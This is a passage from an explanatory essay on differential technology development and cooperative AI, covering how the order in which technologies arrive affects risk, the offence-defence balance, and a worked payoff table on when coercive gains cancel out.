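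Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend looking for opportunities of this kind. Funders and regulators might delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. Protective technologies can make the risky one safer, defend people against it or replace it with something less dangerous. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach; the earlier name goes back to Bostrom. Sandberg argues that such efforts can matter even if every technology eventually arrives, as Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests, because the order of arrival can strongly affect how much danger the world faces. For example, he says vaccines could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas if people had invented them before long sea voyages began.

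The first technology to arrive can also affect what comes later. According to Sandberg, it may attract most of the investment, set the standard, lock in users and influence regulation. If a market adopts a weak check because it was ready first, switching to a better one may therefore be hard. But a check that exploiters will beat in five years can still be worth building if a stronger one will replace it after four years.

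This approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives examples of foresight failing badly. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it in developing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Quantum-resistant encryption is one of his clearest examples of successful anticipation, because researchers are developing it before the computers that would make it necessary.

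Speeding up protective technologies is probably easier than delaying harmful ones. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes Sandbrink and colleagues as warning that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead its development. Sandberg adds that new funding usually meets less resistance than a ban.

According to the foundation's course, what differential development should look like in cooperative AI is an important question without a clear answer, partly because it is hard to design protection against harms that haven't happened yet. The course suggests that even seat belts might not have seemed important before the first car accidents. The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* points out that plans for differential development depend on the idea of a balance between offence and defence. If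 Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, this balance can change direction as investment grows, so a funder may have to support a tool through a period when it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Gains that cancel and gains that add up

Evaluators might avoid much of this forecasting if cooperative capabilities tended to do more good than harm. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that this is true of large and broadly distributed gains in these capabilities, and they support the hypothesis with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

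Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate. Any harm falls on people outside the group, such as the victims of criminals who trade through online reputation systems, or customers of firms that agree to keep prices high. They think the benefits will often be larger if the new competence is widespread, but leave the question open.

Their second argument is that coercive gains tend to cancel out while cooperative gains add up. They compare coercive skill to chess, where training by both players hardly changes who wins. Under the standard chess rating formula, two equal players who each improve by 100 points still score 50 percent against each other. But if only one has improved, that player scores about 64 percent. The gains cancel only once both sides have them, and the slower side loses in the meantime. If exploiters can retrain software in days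 while their victims need months, the victims could lose this way with every new technique.

Even when threats cancel out, both sides have spent resources on them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, since deterrence then requires heavy arming and any war that breaks out is large.

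Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. They add that destructive capabilities often cancel too, through deterrence, and that nuclear weapons haven't made the world more destructive. This record is encouraging but short. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so nuclear powers have deterred each other for 77 years. Even if deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 46 percent chance of lasting that long. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, which is difficult when an exploiter has passed as a cooperator.

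The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. For example, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and states. This is some evidence about where competition leads in the very long run. But we mostly observe the structures that survived, and we can't tell from their success how much others lost along the way.

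The condition that gains be broadly distributed matters a great deal. Suppose people meet at random and only some have a new capability. When two people who have it meet, each gains 1. When someone who has it meets someone who doesn't, the first can take 3 from the second. Two people without it gain nothing from each other.

| Share who have the capability | Average gain with it | Average gain without it | Average for everyone |
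|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | −0.3 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.2 | −2.7 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.0 | Not applicable | 1.0 |

Coercion cancels out completely once everyone has the capability, as Dafoe and colleagues hope. Until then, the average payoff across the population rises while people without the capability lose more and more. If coercion destroyed some wealth, so that the victim lost 4 when the other person gained 3, the average payoff would be negative until half the population had the capability. People who already have it gain most while few others have it, so they have a reason to stop it from spreading.
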